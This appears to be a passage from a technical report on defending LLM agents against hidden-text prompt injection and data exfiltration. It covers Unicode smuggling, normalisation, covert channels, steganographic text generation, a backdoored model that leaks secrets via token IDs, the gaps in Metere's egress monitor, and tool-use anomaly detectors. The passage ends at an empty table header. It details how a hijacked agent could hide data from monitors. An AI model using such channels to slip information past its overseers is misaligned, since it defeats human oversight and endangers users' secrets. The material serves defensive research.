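A long run of invisible characters is further evidence of hidden text. In Graves's binary encoding, the 12 characters of "Reply VIOLET" become an unbroken run of 96 zero-width characters, whereas ordinary writing normally uses joiners one at a time. A length limit is not enough on its own, because the flag of England contains a run of six tag characters and the hidden "Hi" has only two. An attacker can also keep every run short by scattering single characters through a page, so a detector should count the total as well.

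Position is more informative than length. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed testable rules for Unicode 18.0 that identify "misplaced" invisible characters. These include:

- a variation selector with no suitable character directly before it
- a tag character outside a valid emoji sequence
- almost any invisible character that repeats the one before it, such as two joiners in a row
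- a deprecated or unassigned character in any position

The proposal is for software to display a misplaced character as the missing-glyph symbol so that the user notices it, and prompt injection is one of the reasons given. The rule against repeats is effective against binary messages written with two invisible characters, because any printable text in eight-bit ASCII, except a string of capital U's, has two identical bits in a row.

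One gap in the proposed rules is that they do not treat a single variation selector after an ordinary letter as misplaced, even if Unicode has never given that combination a meaning. A stricter scanner can accept only the combinations in Unicode's published lists, but it then has to update its copy of the lists to avoid flagging legitimate combinations that Unicode adds later.

Once a detector has found hidden characters, it can try to decode them. It decodes tag characters with the subtraction shown earlier. For a binary code, it can try each of the two characters as 0 and check whether the result is readable. It can then pass the decoded text to the same injection detectors and secret scanners that inspect visible text. A readable instruction is much stronger evidence of an attack than the presence of hidden characters alone. Failure to decode does not rule out a hidden message, because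 the sender may have used another code or encrypted the text.

Graves also suggests checking code that an agent runs for signs of Unicode decoding, such as a conversion from binary digits to text. This could catch an agent that has found a hidden message and is about to read it. But programmers write similar code for ordinary reasons, so the check would also flag harmless work by coding agents.

### Legitimate uses

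Deleting every invisible character would damage ordinary text. Persian writers use the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) to stop two letters within a word from joining. In the verb meaning "I want", it separates the prefix "mi" from the rest, and the word looks misspelt without it. Several South Asian scripts use joiners to control how consonants combine. For example, the standard Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" contains a zero-width joiner (U+200D).

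Many emojis are sequences held together by the same joiner. A family emoji consists of individual person emojis with joiners between them, and deleting the joiners leaves a row of separate people. Variation selectors control whether some symbols appear in colour and which version of a Chinese character appears. Arabic and Hebrew writers need direction marks when a sentence contains an English name or a number.

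Tag characters have a much narrower use. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag (U+1F3F4), a region code in tag characters ("gbeng" for England), and a closing tag. If software removes the tags, an ordinary black flag remains, as AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* notes. A scanner should exempt only the exact sequences for these flags. If it exempted everything that follows a black flag, an attacker could put one in front of a hidden message.

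Other false alarms come from data that people hide on purpose. Li and colleagues mark documents with groups of four invisible characters repeated throughout the text, and some of the canary documents described earlier contain zero-width characters. A detector would correctly flag both as containing hidden data, but neither is an instruction to the model.

A filter can remove tags outside the three flags with almost no harm. Removing joiners from all text would harm millions of readers, so the filter should check the neighbouring characters first. A non-joiner is normal between two Persian letters but has no ordinary purpose between two English letters.

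### What Unicode normalisation leaves in place

Software often applies one of Unicode's four normalisation forms before it compares text, but this does not remove hidden characters. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025), the forms exist to give equivalent strings a single representation. An accented letter, for example, can be one code point or a plain letter followed by an accent.

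All four Unicode normalization forms first decompose characters into their parts and put the accents in a fixed order. NFD stops there, and NFC then recombines the parts. NFKD and NFKC also replace "compatibility" characters, such as ligatures and full-width letters, with their ordinary equivalents.

| Character | NFC and NFD | NFKC and NFKD |
|---|---|---|
| No-break space | unchanged | ordinary space |
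| "fi" ligature | unchanged | f and i |
| Full-width A | unchanged | A |
| Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin a | unchanged | unchanged |
| Tag characters | unchanged | unchanged |
| Zero-width space, joiner and non-joiner | unchanged | unchanged |
| Variation selectors | unchanged | unchanged |
| Bidirectional controls | unchanged | unchanged |

Removing invisible characters is a separate operation. An older internet standard for preparing strings, by the Network Working Group, lists characters "commonly mapped to nothing" in their own table. Unicode's NFKC_Casefold operation deletes default-ignorable characters, but it also converts capitals to lower case, so software should use the result only for comparison and never as a replacement for an API key or password.

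NFKC is still useful after the invisible characters are removed, because it converts disguised text, such as full-width letters, to ordinary characters. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying it blindly, since it also turns superscripts into ordinary digits, which can change the meaning of a formula. The Consortium also notes that joining two normalised strings can produce one that is not normalised, which is another reason to join the chunks of a streamed reply before normalising it.

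### Microsoft's email signature

In September 2026, Microsoft described its search of email for hidden instructions to AI assistants. Its first rule matched every message that contained a code point from the Tags block. The rule kept matching legitimate messages, all of which contained the flag of England, Scotland or Wales. After Microsoft excluded those flags, the remaining matches came mostly from email-security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers testing or forwarding tag characters.

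The rule fired on about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and on more than 1.3 million the next day. The messages Microsoft sampled were phishing emails about business loans and contained no instructions for an AI system. The senders had put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding". Recipients saw the normal word, but a filter searching for "funding" could miss it because the tag character separated "fun" from "ding". A classifier that works on tokens can also fail, because the usual token for the whole word is gone.

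The campaign used 148 finance-themed domains on 9 February, paused at weekends and continued at high volume for about three months. It accounted for roughly 96% of the messages that the rule flagged. The rule therefore caught many real attacks, but almost none were the prompt injections it was meant to find. Counting every hit as a prompt injection would have greatly overstated the number of attacks on AI assistants.

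A run-length rule would have missed this campaign, since each split needed only one character. A decoder would have found no message, because the character was a tag space. The misplacement rule would have caught the campaign, because a tag character in the middle of an English word is not part of a flag.

Microsoft says that layers of its filter that did not depend on the tag characters, including sender and link reputation and spam classifiers, flagged over 99% of the messages. Microsoft can also render a message as an image and read the visible words from it. The figure shows that the tag characters did not defeat a filter with many independent sources of evidence, but Microsoft sells the filter and the figure covers only its own systems. An agent that reads email through a simple keyword filter lacks these other checks.

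### Cleaning before matching

Microsoft's main advice is to "normalize before you match". If a scanner deletes the invisible characters first, "funding" becomes a whole word again and an ordinary search finds it. Similarly, if the token in the running example has a zero-width space after every character, it won't match a key pattern or a list of known secrets until the scanner removes those zero-width spaces.

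Removing characters from text after a filter has checked it is dangerous, because the removal can create a word the filter would have blocked. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* gives the example of a gateway that blocks the word "delete" but lets "deXlete" through, where X stands for a code point that is not a real character. A program behind the gateway then drops the X, and the forbidden word appears where nothing checks for it. The report has not been maintained since 2014 and newer standards partly replace it, but this argument still holds because it depends only on the order of the two steps.

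In *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements*, Sivonen (2018) considers silent deletion more dangerous than an error or a visible replacement character in similar cases involving malformed data. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's advice, but a replacement character would still split "funding", so the search would fail. Deletion is safe if the scanner checks the remaining text and no later program deletes anything more. An operator who cannot be sure what later programs delete should have the scanner remove at least every character that any of them might remove.

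One pass of cleaning may not be enough. AWS gives an example from Java, a programming language that stores text in 16-bit units. A tag character doesn't fit in one unit, so Java stores it as a pair called surrogates, with a "high" unit followed by a "low" one. Suppose an input contains these four units:

high, high, low, low

An attacker can hide a tag character from a cleaning function in Java by placing its high and low UTF-16 surrogates around those of another tag character. Java reads the middle two surrogates as a tag character. When the function deletes that character, the outer two become adjacent and form a new one. An attacker can nest more pairs in the same way, so no fixed number of passes is enough for a function that removes only complete tag characters.

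AWS therefore repeats the cleaning until the text stops changing, and also deletes unpaired surrogates. It notes that some models can reconstruct a tag character from these, so leaving them in would be risky even without the nesting problem. Python does not store text as surrogate pairs, so AWS's Python version needs only one pass.

The published code and settings need testing before use. The Java function checks for unpaired surrogates using only the last 16 bits of each code point, so it also deletes some valid characters, including rare Chinese ones between U+2D800 and U+2DFFF. AWS also suggests a blocking rule for its Bedrock service, but its sample surrogate pairs for tag characters encode variation selectors instead. Testing the rule with only those samples would not show whether it blocks tag characters.

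Other encodings create the same need for repetition. Li and colleagues found that the page source on Reddit and LinkedIn contained many of the invisible characters in escaped form, where ordinary visible symbols spell out the code point. A scanner that looks for the characters themselves finds none, but a later program may convert the escapes back. Normalisation can reveal a new layer too. NFKC turns a full-width percent sign into an ordinary one, which may complete a percent-encoded character that the scanner has not yet decoded. A sound order for the copy that the scanner inspects is:

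1. Join the chunks of a streamed message and undo escapes such as those in JSON, HTML and web addresses.
2. Delete default-ignorable characters and unpaired surrogates.
3. Apply NFKC.
4. Repeat the first three steps until the text stops changing.
5. Search the result for secrets, keywords and planted instructions.

The scanner should limit the number of rounds and block or hold any text that is still changing at the limit. It also needs a size limit after normalisation, which can lengthen text. The Unicode Consortium lists one Arabic character that NFKC expands to 18 characters. If the software redacts matches, it must record each remaining character's position in the original text, or it will remove the wrong part.

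This strict cleaning suits the copy that the scanner reads, because nobody will see it. The model needs a less strictly cleaned copy, which keeps joiners in Persian and the tags in the three flags but drops misplaced characters. If the scanner approves a cleaned copy and the model receives the original, a hidden message still gets through.

Even light cleaning can cause problems when an agent edits files. If the software strips characters when the agent reads a document and the agent then writes the whole document back, it deletes those characters from the user's file without being asked. An edit that must match the existing text exactly may fail. The software can instead show the model a visible marker in place of each suspicious character and restore the original when the agent saves. This also restores any hidden message, so the software should first tell the user what it found.

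The cleaning has to cover every input to the model, not only web pages. It also has to cover replies and tool arguments, because a model can write invisible characters as well as read them. For example, an agent could add them to the end of a web address, and the person approving the request wouldn't see them.

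## Data hidden in ordinary-looking outgoing messages

An agent can still hide data in a message after a scanner has deleted the invisible characters. Suppose the operator in the running example lets the posting tool send text to only one site, a public forum. The hijacked agent posts the summary the user asked for, but encodes the token by putting two spaces after some words and one after others. The attacker reads the post and converts the spacing back into the token. The destination allow-list doesn't block the post because the forum is on it, and a secret scanner finds nothing because it doesn't treat spacing as an encoding.

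Spacing used to hide data in a message is a covert channel, a way of sending data through a feature of the message that isn't meant to carry any.

### The confinement problem

The term comes from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which asks how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the data leaking to the program's owner. Wrong results give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves none.

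Some of Lampson's examples are simple, such as a program that writes the data to a file its owner can read later. Others are harder to prevent. The program can encode data in the bill for its services, which its owner has to receive. It can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program running at the same time can read a signal from the changes in speed. Lampson called only this last kind a covert channel, and called the bill a legitimate channel. The broader definition used here covers both. An agent's message is most like the bill, because it has to be sent and can be written in more than one way.

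Lampson's full solution is to let the customer determine everything that goes into channels such as a bill. A customer can work out a bill from published prices, but a user who had to determine every word of an agent's message would have little need for the agent. An easier option, for a customer who can accept some leakage, is to limit how much data a channel can carry. For example, restricting the form of a bill cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. A low limit slows a leak but doesn't stop it, because a suitable code can get data through a noisy channel even when the signal is very weak.

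### Features that can carry data

The table shows how much of each feature an agent would need in order to send a random 40-character key, which contains 240 bits. The figures assume two options per choice, except for field order and message size.

| Feature | Choice that carries data | Needed for a 240-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | Latin letter or its Cyrillic twin | 240 letters that have a twin |
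| Spacing | One space or two | 240 gaps between words |
| Punctuation | Single mark or repeated mark | 240 marks |
| Field order in structured data | Any order of the fields | 16 messages with eight fields each |
| Word choice | One of two synonyms | 240 replaceable words |
| Timing | Short or long wait between messages | 241 messages |
| Message size | One of 1,024 lengths | 24 messages |

The order of fields in a JSON message can hide data efficiently because the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of fields. Eight fields have 8! = 40,320 orders, so one message can carry log2 40,320, or about 15.3 bits. Programs that read JSON normally ignore field order, so the receiving service processes the message as usual.

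Look-alike letters (homoglyphs) are different characters with nearly the same shape, such as the Latin "a" (U+0061) and the Cyrillic "а" (U+0430). A message can encode hidden bits in the choice between them. They can also hide a word from a filter, because a search for "password" fails if the "o" is Cyrillic. Unicode normalisation doesn't convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones, so a scanner needs a separate table that maps each look-alike to one standard letter. Applying that table to all text would corrupt Russian. A safer rule changes only words that mix alphabets, although it misses a short English word spelled entirely with Cyrillic look-alikes.

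*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes data hidden in spacing, fonts or look-alike letters as fragile, because normalisation, file conversion or copying and pasting can destroy it. Statistics on spacing or punctuation can also reveal it. Data hidden in the wording survives normalisation, conversion and copying. Hiding data this way is called linguistic steganography. Older methods encode data in the choice between synonyms, British and American spellings, or different arrangements of a sentence. They hold little data, because only some words and sentences have a good substitute.

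Images and audio have far more room for hidden data than text does, and a monitor that reads only text cannot inspect them.

### Measuring capacity

To say how well a defence closes a channel, Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, measures how much the receiver still learns. The sender hides a random bit X, the defence changes the message, and the receiver's program outputs its best reading, Y. The remaining capacity is the mutual information between the two:

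I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log2 [p(x,y) ÷ (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over the combinations of sent and recovered bits. p(x,y) is how often a combination occurs, and p(x) p(y) is how often it would occur if the two bits were unrelated.

Suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the receiver always recovers it. The sent and recovered bits are then (0,0) half the time and (1,1) the other half. If the bits were unrelated, each of these pairs would occur a quarter of the time, so the ratio of actual to unrelated probability is ½ ÷ ¼ = 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1. The sum is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit.

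If the receiver guesses at random, each of the four combinations occurs a quarter of the time. Unrelated bits would produce the same frequencies, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the capacity is 0.

A receiver that is always wrong also gets 1 bit per use of the channel, because it can reverse every answer, so 0% accuracy is as bad for the defender as 100%. A receiver that is right 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions, gets 0.53 bits per use. A 240-bit key would then take about 450 uses instead of 240.

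Chance patterns in a small sample make the measured capacity slightly too high. Metere subtracts a standard correction (about 0.0007 for 1,000 bits) and sets any negative result to zero.

A more serious limitation is that the measure gives only a lower bound on what the message reveals about X, because Y is the output of one particular decoder, and decoding can lose information but never add it. If the result is zero, this decoder recovered nothing about X, but a better one might.

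### Metere's monitor

All outgoing message text passes through the monitor at a single point in the integration layer. At each stage, the monitor can pass the text on, rewrite it, delay it or cancel the message. A cancellation is final. The monitor also cancels the message if an enforcing stage crashes.

To normalise a message, the software removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters, applies Unicode normalisation and puts JSON fields in a fixed order. Metere calls this step lossless and says zero-width characters have no legitimate use in agent text, but Persian and many emojis use them.

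**Block known secrets.** The next check cancels messages that contain credentials or values that the software labelled as sensitive when they came in.

A scanner looks for base64 or hexadecimal strings, high entropy and text that doesn't compress well. It then estimates how many hidden bits the message could hold, counting up to 6 bits for each base64 character. The estimate is deliberately high, so it also includes harmless attachments and random identifiers. A related check flags messages that repeat an earlier one with only cosmetic changes.

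One rewriting component reduces runs of spaces and repeated punctuation to a standard form. Another changes the wording, and the operator can choose between two versions. The rule-based version replaces each listed synonym, contraction and passive construction with one fixed alternative. The other uses a language model to rephrase the whole message, with a fixed prompt that includes instructions to treat the text as data and not to follow any instructions in it.

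The monitor can control the timing of outgoing messages by adding a random delay to each one, limiting their number and volume, or releasing them at a fixed pace. It can also send filler messages to hide when the agent is active, but this is off by default.

The monitor gives each destination an allowance of hidden bits that refills at a set rate. It deducts the scanner's estimate for each message and delays or cancels suspicious messages once the allowance runs out. With an allowance of 100 bits that refills at 10 bits an hour, sending a 240-bit key to one destination takes at least 14 hours if the scanner counts every hidden bit.

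When first installed, the monitor enforces only normalisation and the check for known secrets. The scanner and the rewriting components only log what they would have done, so the operator can check whether they would disrupt ordinary messages before enforcing them.

### The text results

Metere wrote a program to hide random secrets in each channel and another to recover them, then ran 20 trials for each combination of channel and setting.

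| Channel | Default setting | Every stage enforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters (three kinds) | closed | closed |
| Look-alike letters | closed | closed |
| JSON field order | closed | closed |
| Spacing | full payload, flagged | closed |
| Punctuation | full payload, flagged | closed |
| Synonyms | full payload, flagged | closed |
| Base64 | full payload, flagged | closed |
| Timing | not measured | closed |

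"Closed" means a measured capacity of zero. With the default setting, the monitor flagged data hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms and base64 in every trial, but the receiver still got the full payload. An operator who keeps this setting would learn of these leaks from a log, after the data had been sent.

A separate test of the rule-based rewriter ran 40 trials on each of four wording channels: synonyms carrying one bit per word, synonyms carrying two, contractions, and active or passive voice. The rewriter reduced the capacity of all four to zero. The receiver's accuracy was 51.6% for each, the same score a decoder would get by always giving one answer if slightly more than half of the secret bits happened to match it.

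Metere lists message size as a channel but gives no result for it. For the default setting, Metere reports an average reduction of 60.2% across eleven channels, but the results list only ten. The nine with a default figure average 55.6%. One illustration shows normalisation removing extra spaces, but in the test the spacing channel stayed fully open until the rewriting stage was enforcing.

### What the zeros leave out

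Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the monitor, and Metere also wrote the programs that attacked it. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but the same person chose which synonyms the attack would use and which ones the defence would replace. The rule-based rewriter can close a synonym channel only if its list contains the words, and a language has far more near-synonyms than any list. Metere says operators should add new attacks for their own field to the test, which would help if people outside the company wrote them.

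The timing result is also narrower than it looks. Rounding send times to a grid left about a fifth of the channel open, and Metere closed it by releasing messages at a fixed pace. But the fixed pace only sets a minimum wait between messages. Metere tested an attacker who sends faster than that pace, so every message queues and the gaps come out equal. An agent that sends more slowly can leave some release slots empty, and an observer can read the pattern. With one slot every 10 seconds and one bit per slot, 240 bits would take 40 minutes. Filling the empty slots with other messages would hide the pattern, but few users would want their agent to send colleagues filler emails. Even then, according to Metere, the agent's choice whether to send something always leaks one bit.

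Metere reports a 100% detection rate but no test on harmless traffic, so there is no measured false-positive rate. Metere says the default setting guarantees no false positives at installation, but bases this on the argument that the enforced steps are lossless.

Metere reports no capacity results for the model-based rewriter because its output varies and it needs a live model, but argues that it must be stronger than the rule-based version because it replaces all of the attacker's wording. However, if the model is unavailable, the monitor passes the text through unchanged. Metere recommends running only one of the two rewriters, so an operator who chose the model has no defence against data hidden in word choices during an outage. Switching automatically to the rule-based version would reduce that gap. The text may also contain instructions that get past the fixed prompt and take control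 of the rewriting model.

### Text that no detector can distinguish

The attacks in Metere's test edit an existing message. A language model can also hide data in a message as it writes it, so there is no original to compare it with. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) describes this approach.

Software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. To hide data, the sender uses the secret bits to pick tokens instead, as in the word-choice layer of the canary documents described earlier. Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of ½, and "large" and "huge" ¼ each. The sender gives "big" the code 0, "large" 10 and "huge" 11. If the secret looks random, as encrypted data does, "big" comes up half the time and the others a quarter of the time each, just as they would in the model's normal output.

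The match is rarely this neat. If two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a one-bit code uses each of them half the time, and a detector could notice the difference over a long text. Researchers measure this difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ Pc log2(Pc ÷ Ps)

Pc is the probability of a word in ordinary text, and Ps is its probability in text with hidden data. In this example, D is 0.6 × log2 1.2 + 0.4 × log2 0.8, or about 0.03 bits per choice. Yan and colleagues list several newer methods that reduce D to zero. The two kinds of text then have identical statistics, so no detector can do better than guessing from the text alone.

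Yan and colleagues warn that this guarantee applies to comparisons with a model's ordinary output, not with human writing. The difference between model output and human writing helps someone looking for hidden messages among people's posts, but it is little help with agents, whose messages are supposed to read like a model's output.

These methods are still hard to use through planted instructions. They require control over how the software picks each token, which a web page normally can't change. An agent that can run code could use a second model to write the message, but the receiver then needs the same model and prompt to decode it. Hosted models don't always give the same probabilities for the same prompt, and the receiver's software may divide the text into tokens differently, which corrupts the hidden data. The agent and the attacker also have to agree on a code, and if the planted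 page describes it, a defender who has saved the page can read the description too.

Without these obstacles, a message could hide a lot of data. A text can hide at most as many bits as the total entropy of the model's token choices. At an average of 2 bits per token, the 240-bit key would fit in 120 tokens, fewer than in a typical email. Metere's budget wouldn't count these bits, because the scanner would treat the text as ordinary. The monitor could instead count 2 bits against the budget for every token the agent sends, but a budget low enough to protect the key would then stop the agent after one short message.

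Many detectors exist for less perfect methods of hiding data. Yan and colleagues review 60, nearly all of them trained neural networks. Only five can use an LLM, and most of the recent detectors rely on BERT, a much older language model. Researchers usually test detectors on film reviews, tweets and news articles, which have little in common with an agent's tool calls. They usually report accuracy or F1 on roughly equal numbers of clean and altered texts, so the results are a poor guide to precision when hidden messages are rare.

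### A model trained to leak

An attacker can build a code into the model to avoid having to agree on one. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who publishes a free model that hides parts of its input in its replies. They trained two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, to encode each bit by choosing a token with an even ID for 0 or an odd ID for 1. The attacker needs only the model's published output to recover the hidden data, while the user sees just a working assistant.

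The Llama model sent a new secret without error 87.4% of the time on prompts from the training set, and between 52% and 56% of the time on unfamiliar prompts. Each secret was four lower-case letters, which Meier and colleagues describe as 32 bits, but there are only 456,976 such combinations, or about 19 bits of information. An API key contains more than ten times as much information, and accuracy fell sharply for secrets longer than those in training.

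In the test, readers correctly classified 79% to 80% of single replies, where guessing would give 50%, although the abstract says that the models can evade human detection. When readers saw an altered reply beside a clean one, they picked the altered one 86% to 91% of the time. Many altered replies were recognizable by their odd spellings and capital letters. Unlike ordinary users, the readers knew what to look for, but the result suggests that an automatic detector could also catch this method.

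Further training on clean examples removed the behaviour. After about 1,500 examples, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 65% and no secret came through intact. The 65% may overstate what remained, because every lower-case letter begins with the same three bits in the encoding used. A model that reproduced only those bits and guessed the rest would score about 69%. After 7,000 examples the share was 50%, the same as guessing. Customers who use a hosted model can't retrain it this way, but they can rewrite its output.

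### Limits of rewriting

Rewriting a message works even when nobody can detect the hidden data, because it replaces the word choices that encode the data. Meier and colleagues say paraphrasing is effective against their own attack, since each changed token has an even chance of flipping a bit, and an added or missing token shifts everything after it. In an early experiment reported in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 cut hidden data to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text but lowered answer quality by 8% on one of two benchmarks. At that rate, a 240-bit key would need about 80 kilobytes of text.

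A rewriter that preserves meaning also preserves data hidden in the meaning. If an agent recommends one of eight restaurants, its choice can carry 3 bits, and a faithful paraphrase has to name the same restaurant. *Semantic Steganography* (2024) tests a method of hiding data in a text's meaning, and reports that the data partly survived paraphrasing that replaced all the words. This contradicts Metere's assumption that a full rephrasing must remove more than any list of rules, because rephrasing may change more of the wording but still keeps the agent's choice of what to say.

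Rewriting can also damage the message. Changing the indentation or replacing `==` with `=` can change or break a Python program. Substituting a synonym makes a quotation inaccurate and may change the meaning of a contract. Metere recognises that aggressive settings can alter or block long code blocks and formatted tables, but doesn't measure how often.

If an operator exempts code and quotations from rewriting, an agent could hide data there, for instance in variable names. Metere's monitor already has a similar gap. It reads only the text of a message, so structured elements such as buttons and forms need a separate check.

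## Detecting abnormal tool use

Encoding a secret can hide it from any check that reads content, but the agent still has to make a tool call to send it. A behavioural detector monitors which tools an agent calls, in what order, how often and with what arguments, and raises an alarm when the pattern breaks a rule or differs from the agent's usual behaviour.

*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a series of individually permitted actions can together break a rule, even without an attacker. For instance, an agent may have permission to read customer records and to send email, but not to email the records.

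### What a detector can observe

Suppose the agent in the running example often summarises web pages and posts the summaries to a team's site.

| Observation | Usual for this agent | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Fetching and posting | Running a shell command |
| Arguments | A few paragraphs of text | A long random string |
| Order | Fetch, then post | Read a credential file, then post |
| Rate | A few calls a minute | Hundreds of calls a minute |
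| Volume | 2 kilobytes per post | 5 megabytes per post |
| Destination | The team's site | An address it has never used |
| Fit with the task | Posts when the user asks for a post | Posts when the user asked only for a summary |

Software in the integration layer can record most of these with little overhead. Fit with the task is the hardest to measure because the detector has to interpret the user's request. An unusual pattern is not always an attack. *TraceAegis* attributes anomalies to manipulated tool responses, but also to users who ask for something outside the agent's intended scope.

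Detectors apply written rules to these observations, compare a run with a statistical model of normal behaviour, or use a second language model to judge each step.

### Written rules

A rule such as "no outside post after reading a credential file" needs a little memory. The software sets a flag when the agent reads such a file and blocks outside posts while the flag is set. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally defines such a monitor, whose state is the set of tools the agent may currently use. Reading from an untrusted source removes a fixed list of tools from the set, and a trusted input can add tools to it.

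If that list included the posting tool, fetching the web page in the running example would disable posting, so instructions on the page could no longer make the agent post anything. But the agent also couldn't post summaries, which is its job. The fetching tool would still be available, and the agent could leak the token by including it in a web address it fetches.

Other systems supply a library of rules. *ClawSentry* (2026) comes with 25 patterns for problems such as goal hijacking, data theft and privilege abuse. Each pattern can combine weighted regular expressions with filters for known false alarms, and operators can replace the library with their own. *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the secret detector PRISM, adds fixed controls on risky tools, protected files and private networks. Zhang and colleagues' gate also enforces volume quotas. It requires approval when an agent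 repeats an effect, and denies the request if nobody is available to approve it.

Rules need no training data, and an operator can see why one fired. But they catch only what somebody thought to forbid. In the running example, the rule about credential files wouldn't fire, because the token is already in the agent's context from an earlier job, so the agent doesn't open a file to get it.

### A small sequence model

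A statistical model learns normal behaviour from records of past runs. A very simple one counts how often each tool follows each other tool, then scores a new run by how surprising its steps are:

score = Σ −log2 P(next call | last call)

P(next call | last call) is the share of past occurrences of the last call that were followed by the next call. A call that follows half the time adds 1 bit to the score, and one that follows 1% of the time adds 6.6 bits. The table shows the scores of two runs that both begin by fetching a page.

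| Run | Step | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Fetch, then fetch again | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| | Fetch, then save a note | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| | Save a note, then post | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| | **Total** | | **3.1** |
| Unusual | Fetch, then fetch again | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| | Fetch, then read a credential file | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| | Read a credential file, then post | 0.02 | 5.6 |
| | **Total** | | **13.3** |

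Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. After the first fetch, the usual run has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the unusual run has a probability of 0.0001.

*ProbGuard* (2025) uses a related model, a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. It estimates the probability that a run will remain safe and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. It therefore needs a definition of "unsafe" as well as the Markov chain.

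### Where to set the threshold

The score of 13.3 bits corresponds to a probability of 0.0001 for one exact run. A threshold at that level could flag more than one harmless run in 10,000, because many other rare runs are possible. With 20 tools, there are 20³ = 8,000 possible three-step continuations. If 100 of those were harmless and each had a probability of 0.0001, they would together make up 1% of all runs.

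The operator therefore has to measure false alarms on harmless runs that the model did not learn from. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Threshold (bits) | Harmless runs flagged, out of 10,000 | Flags the unusual run? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 500 | Yes |
| 10 | 150 | Yes |
| 13 | 40 | Yes |
| 15 | 10 | No |

A threshold of 13 bits flags the unusual run, which is the attack, but also raises 40 false alarms per 10,000 harmless runs. Raising the threshold to 15 bits cuts the false alarms from 40 to 10 but misses the attack.

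Every step adds to the total, so a long run can score high even if it is harmless. A harmless run of 30 steps at 1 bit each scores 30 bits, far more than the unusual run. Dividing by the number of steps corrects for length, but an attacker can then lower the score by adding ordinary steps. The unusual run averages 4.4 bits per step, but if the agent takes another 27 steps at 1 bit each, the average falls to about 1.3. A detector can instead score every group of three consecutive steps and use the highest result, so that steps before or after a suspicious group don't affect that group's score.

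### New tasks, new tools and changing habits

If a tool never appears in the training records, the model gives it a probability of zero, which makes the score infinite. Developers usually avoid this by adding 1 to every count. Suppose an operator gives the agent a calendar as its 20th tool, and the training records contain 980 steps that followed a fetch. The probability of using the calendar after a fetch is then 1 ÷ (980 + 20) = 0.001, which adds 10 bits. The records don't show what follows the calendar, so whichever step comes next has a probability of 1/20 and adds another 4.3 bits. A harmless use of the calendar therefore scores 14.3 bits, more than the attack in the worked example.

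Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured this effect in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They trained two simple detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent runs, then hid tool names during testing to imitate new tools. One detector was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and the other was a small neural network that reads the tool calls in order.

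| | All tools familiar | No tools familiar |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, logistic regression | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| False-positive rate, neural network | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| AUROC, logistic regression | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| AUROC, neural network | 0.936 | 0.674 |

The neural network did better than the method it was compared with when the tools were familiar from training, but worse once the share of calls using unfamiliar tools passed a point somewhere between 23% and 52%. Much of this decline was avoidable because the network's training data had contained no unknown tools. When Abbasi and colleagues replaced a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training, its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, though its AUROC still fell to 0.794 when no tools were familiar.

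Moving the threshold doesn't fully solve the problem either. In another test, the researchers held back a whole field of work, such as email or coding, and reset the threshold to produce the usual number of alerts there. If 2% of runs were attacks, the neural network would catch only 12% to 27% of the attacks. Resetting the threshold controlled the analysts' workload, but the detector still ranked many harmless runs above attacks.

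An agent's normal tool use can also change without any new tools. A finance agent may make far more payments at the end of a quarter, or a team may start posting to a different site. Retraining on recent runs keeps the model up to date, but an attacker who can influence those runs may be able to gradually make bad behaviour look normal. To prevent this, the operator has to check runs before adding them to the training data, and attacks that the detector missed are the hardest to find.

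### The fraud-detection layer

Banks have long looked for fraud in patterns of behaviour, such as a burst of payments or a login from a new device. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, applied the idea to agents. Before a tool call runs, their detector calculates 42 features from the session so far:

- 11 from the current prompt, such as its length and suspicious keywords
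- 8 from the session, such as retries, refused actions and the variety of tools used
- 6 from the proposed call, including whether the tool fits the user's request
- 6 from the context, such as whether it contains untrusted content or sensitive resources
- 11 from the course of the session, such as rising risk, bursts of risky calls, new email recipients, and the number of turns between a sensitive read and an outside send

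XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, turns these features into a risk score. The software allows the call if the score is low and blocks it if the score is high. For scores in between, it can disable powerful tools or ask the user to confirm.

Yu and colleagues generated their entire dataset of 12,000 interactions from templates. They used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The test set had 1,200 harmless and 1,200 adversarial interactions. The attacks followed four patterns of two to four turns, such as reading a sensitive file and then emailing it to an outside address.

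| Detector | Precision | Recall | Attacks stopped | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
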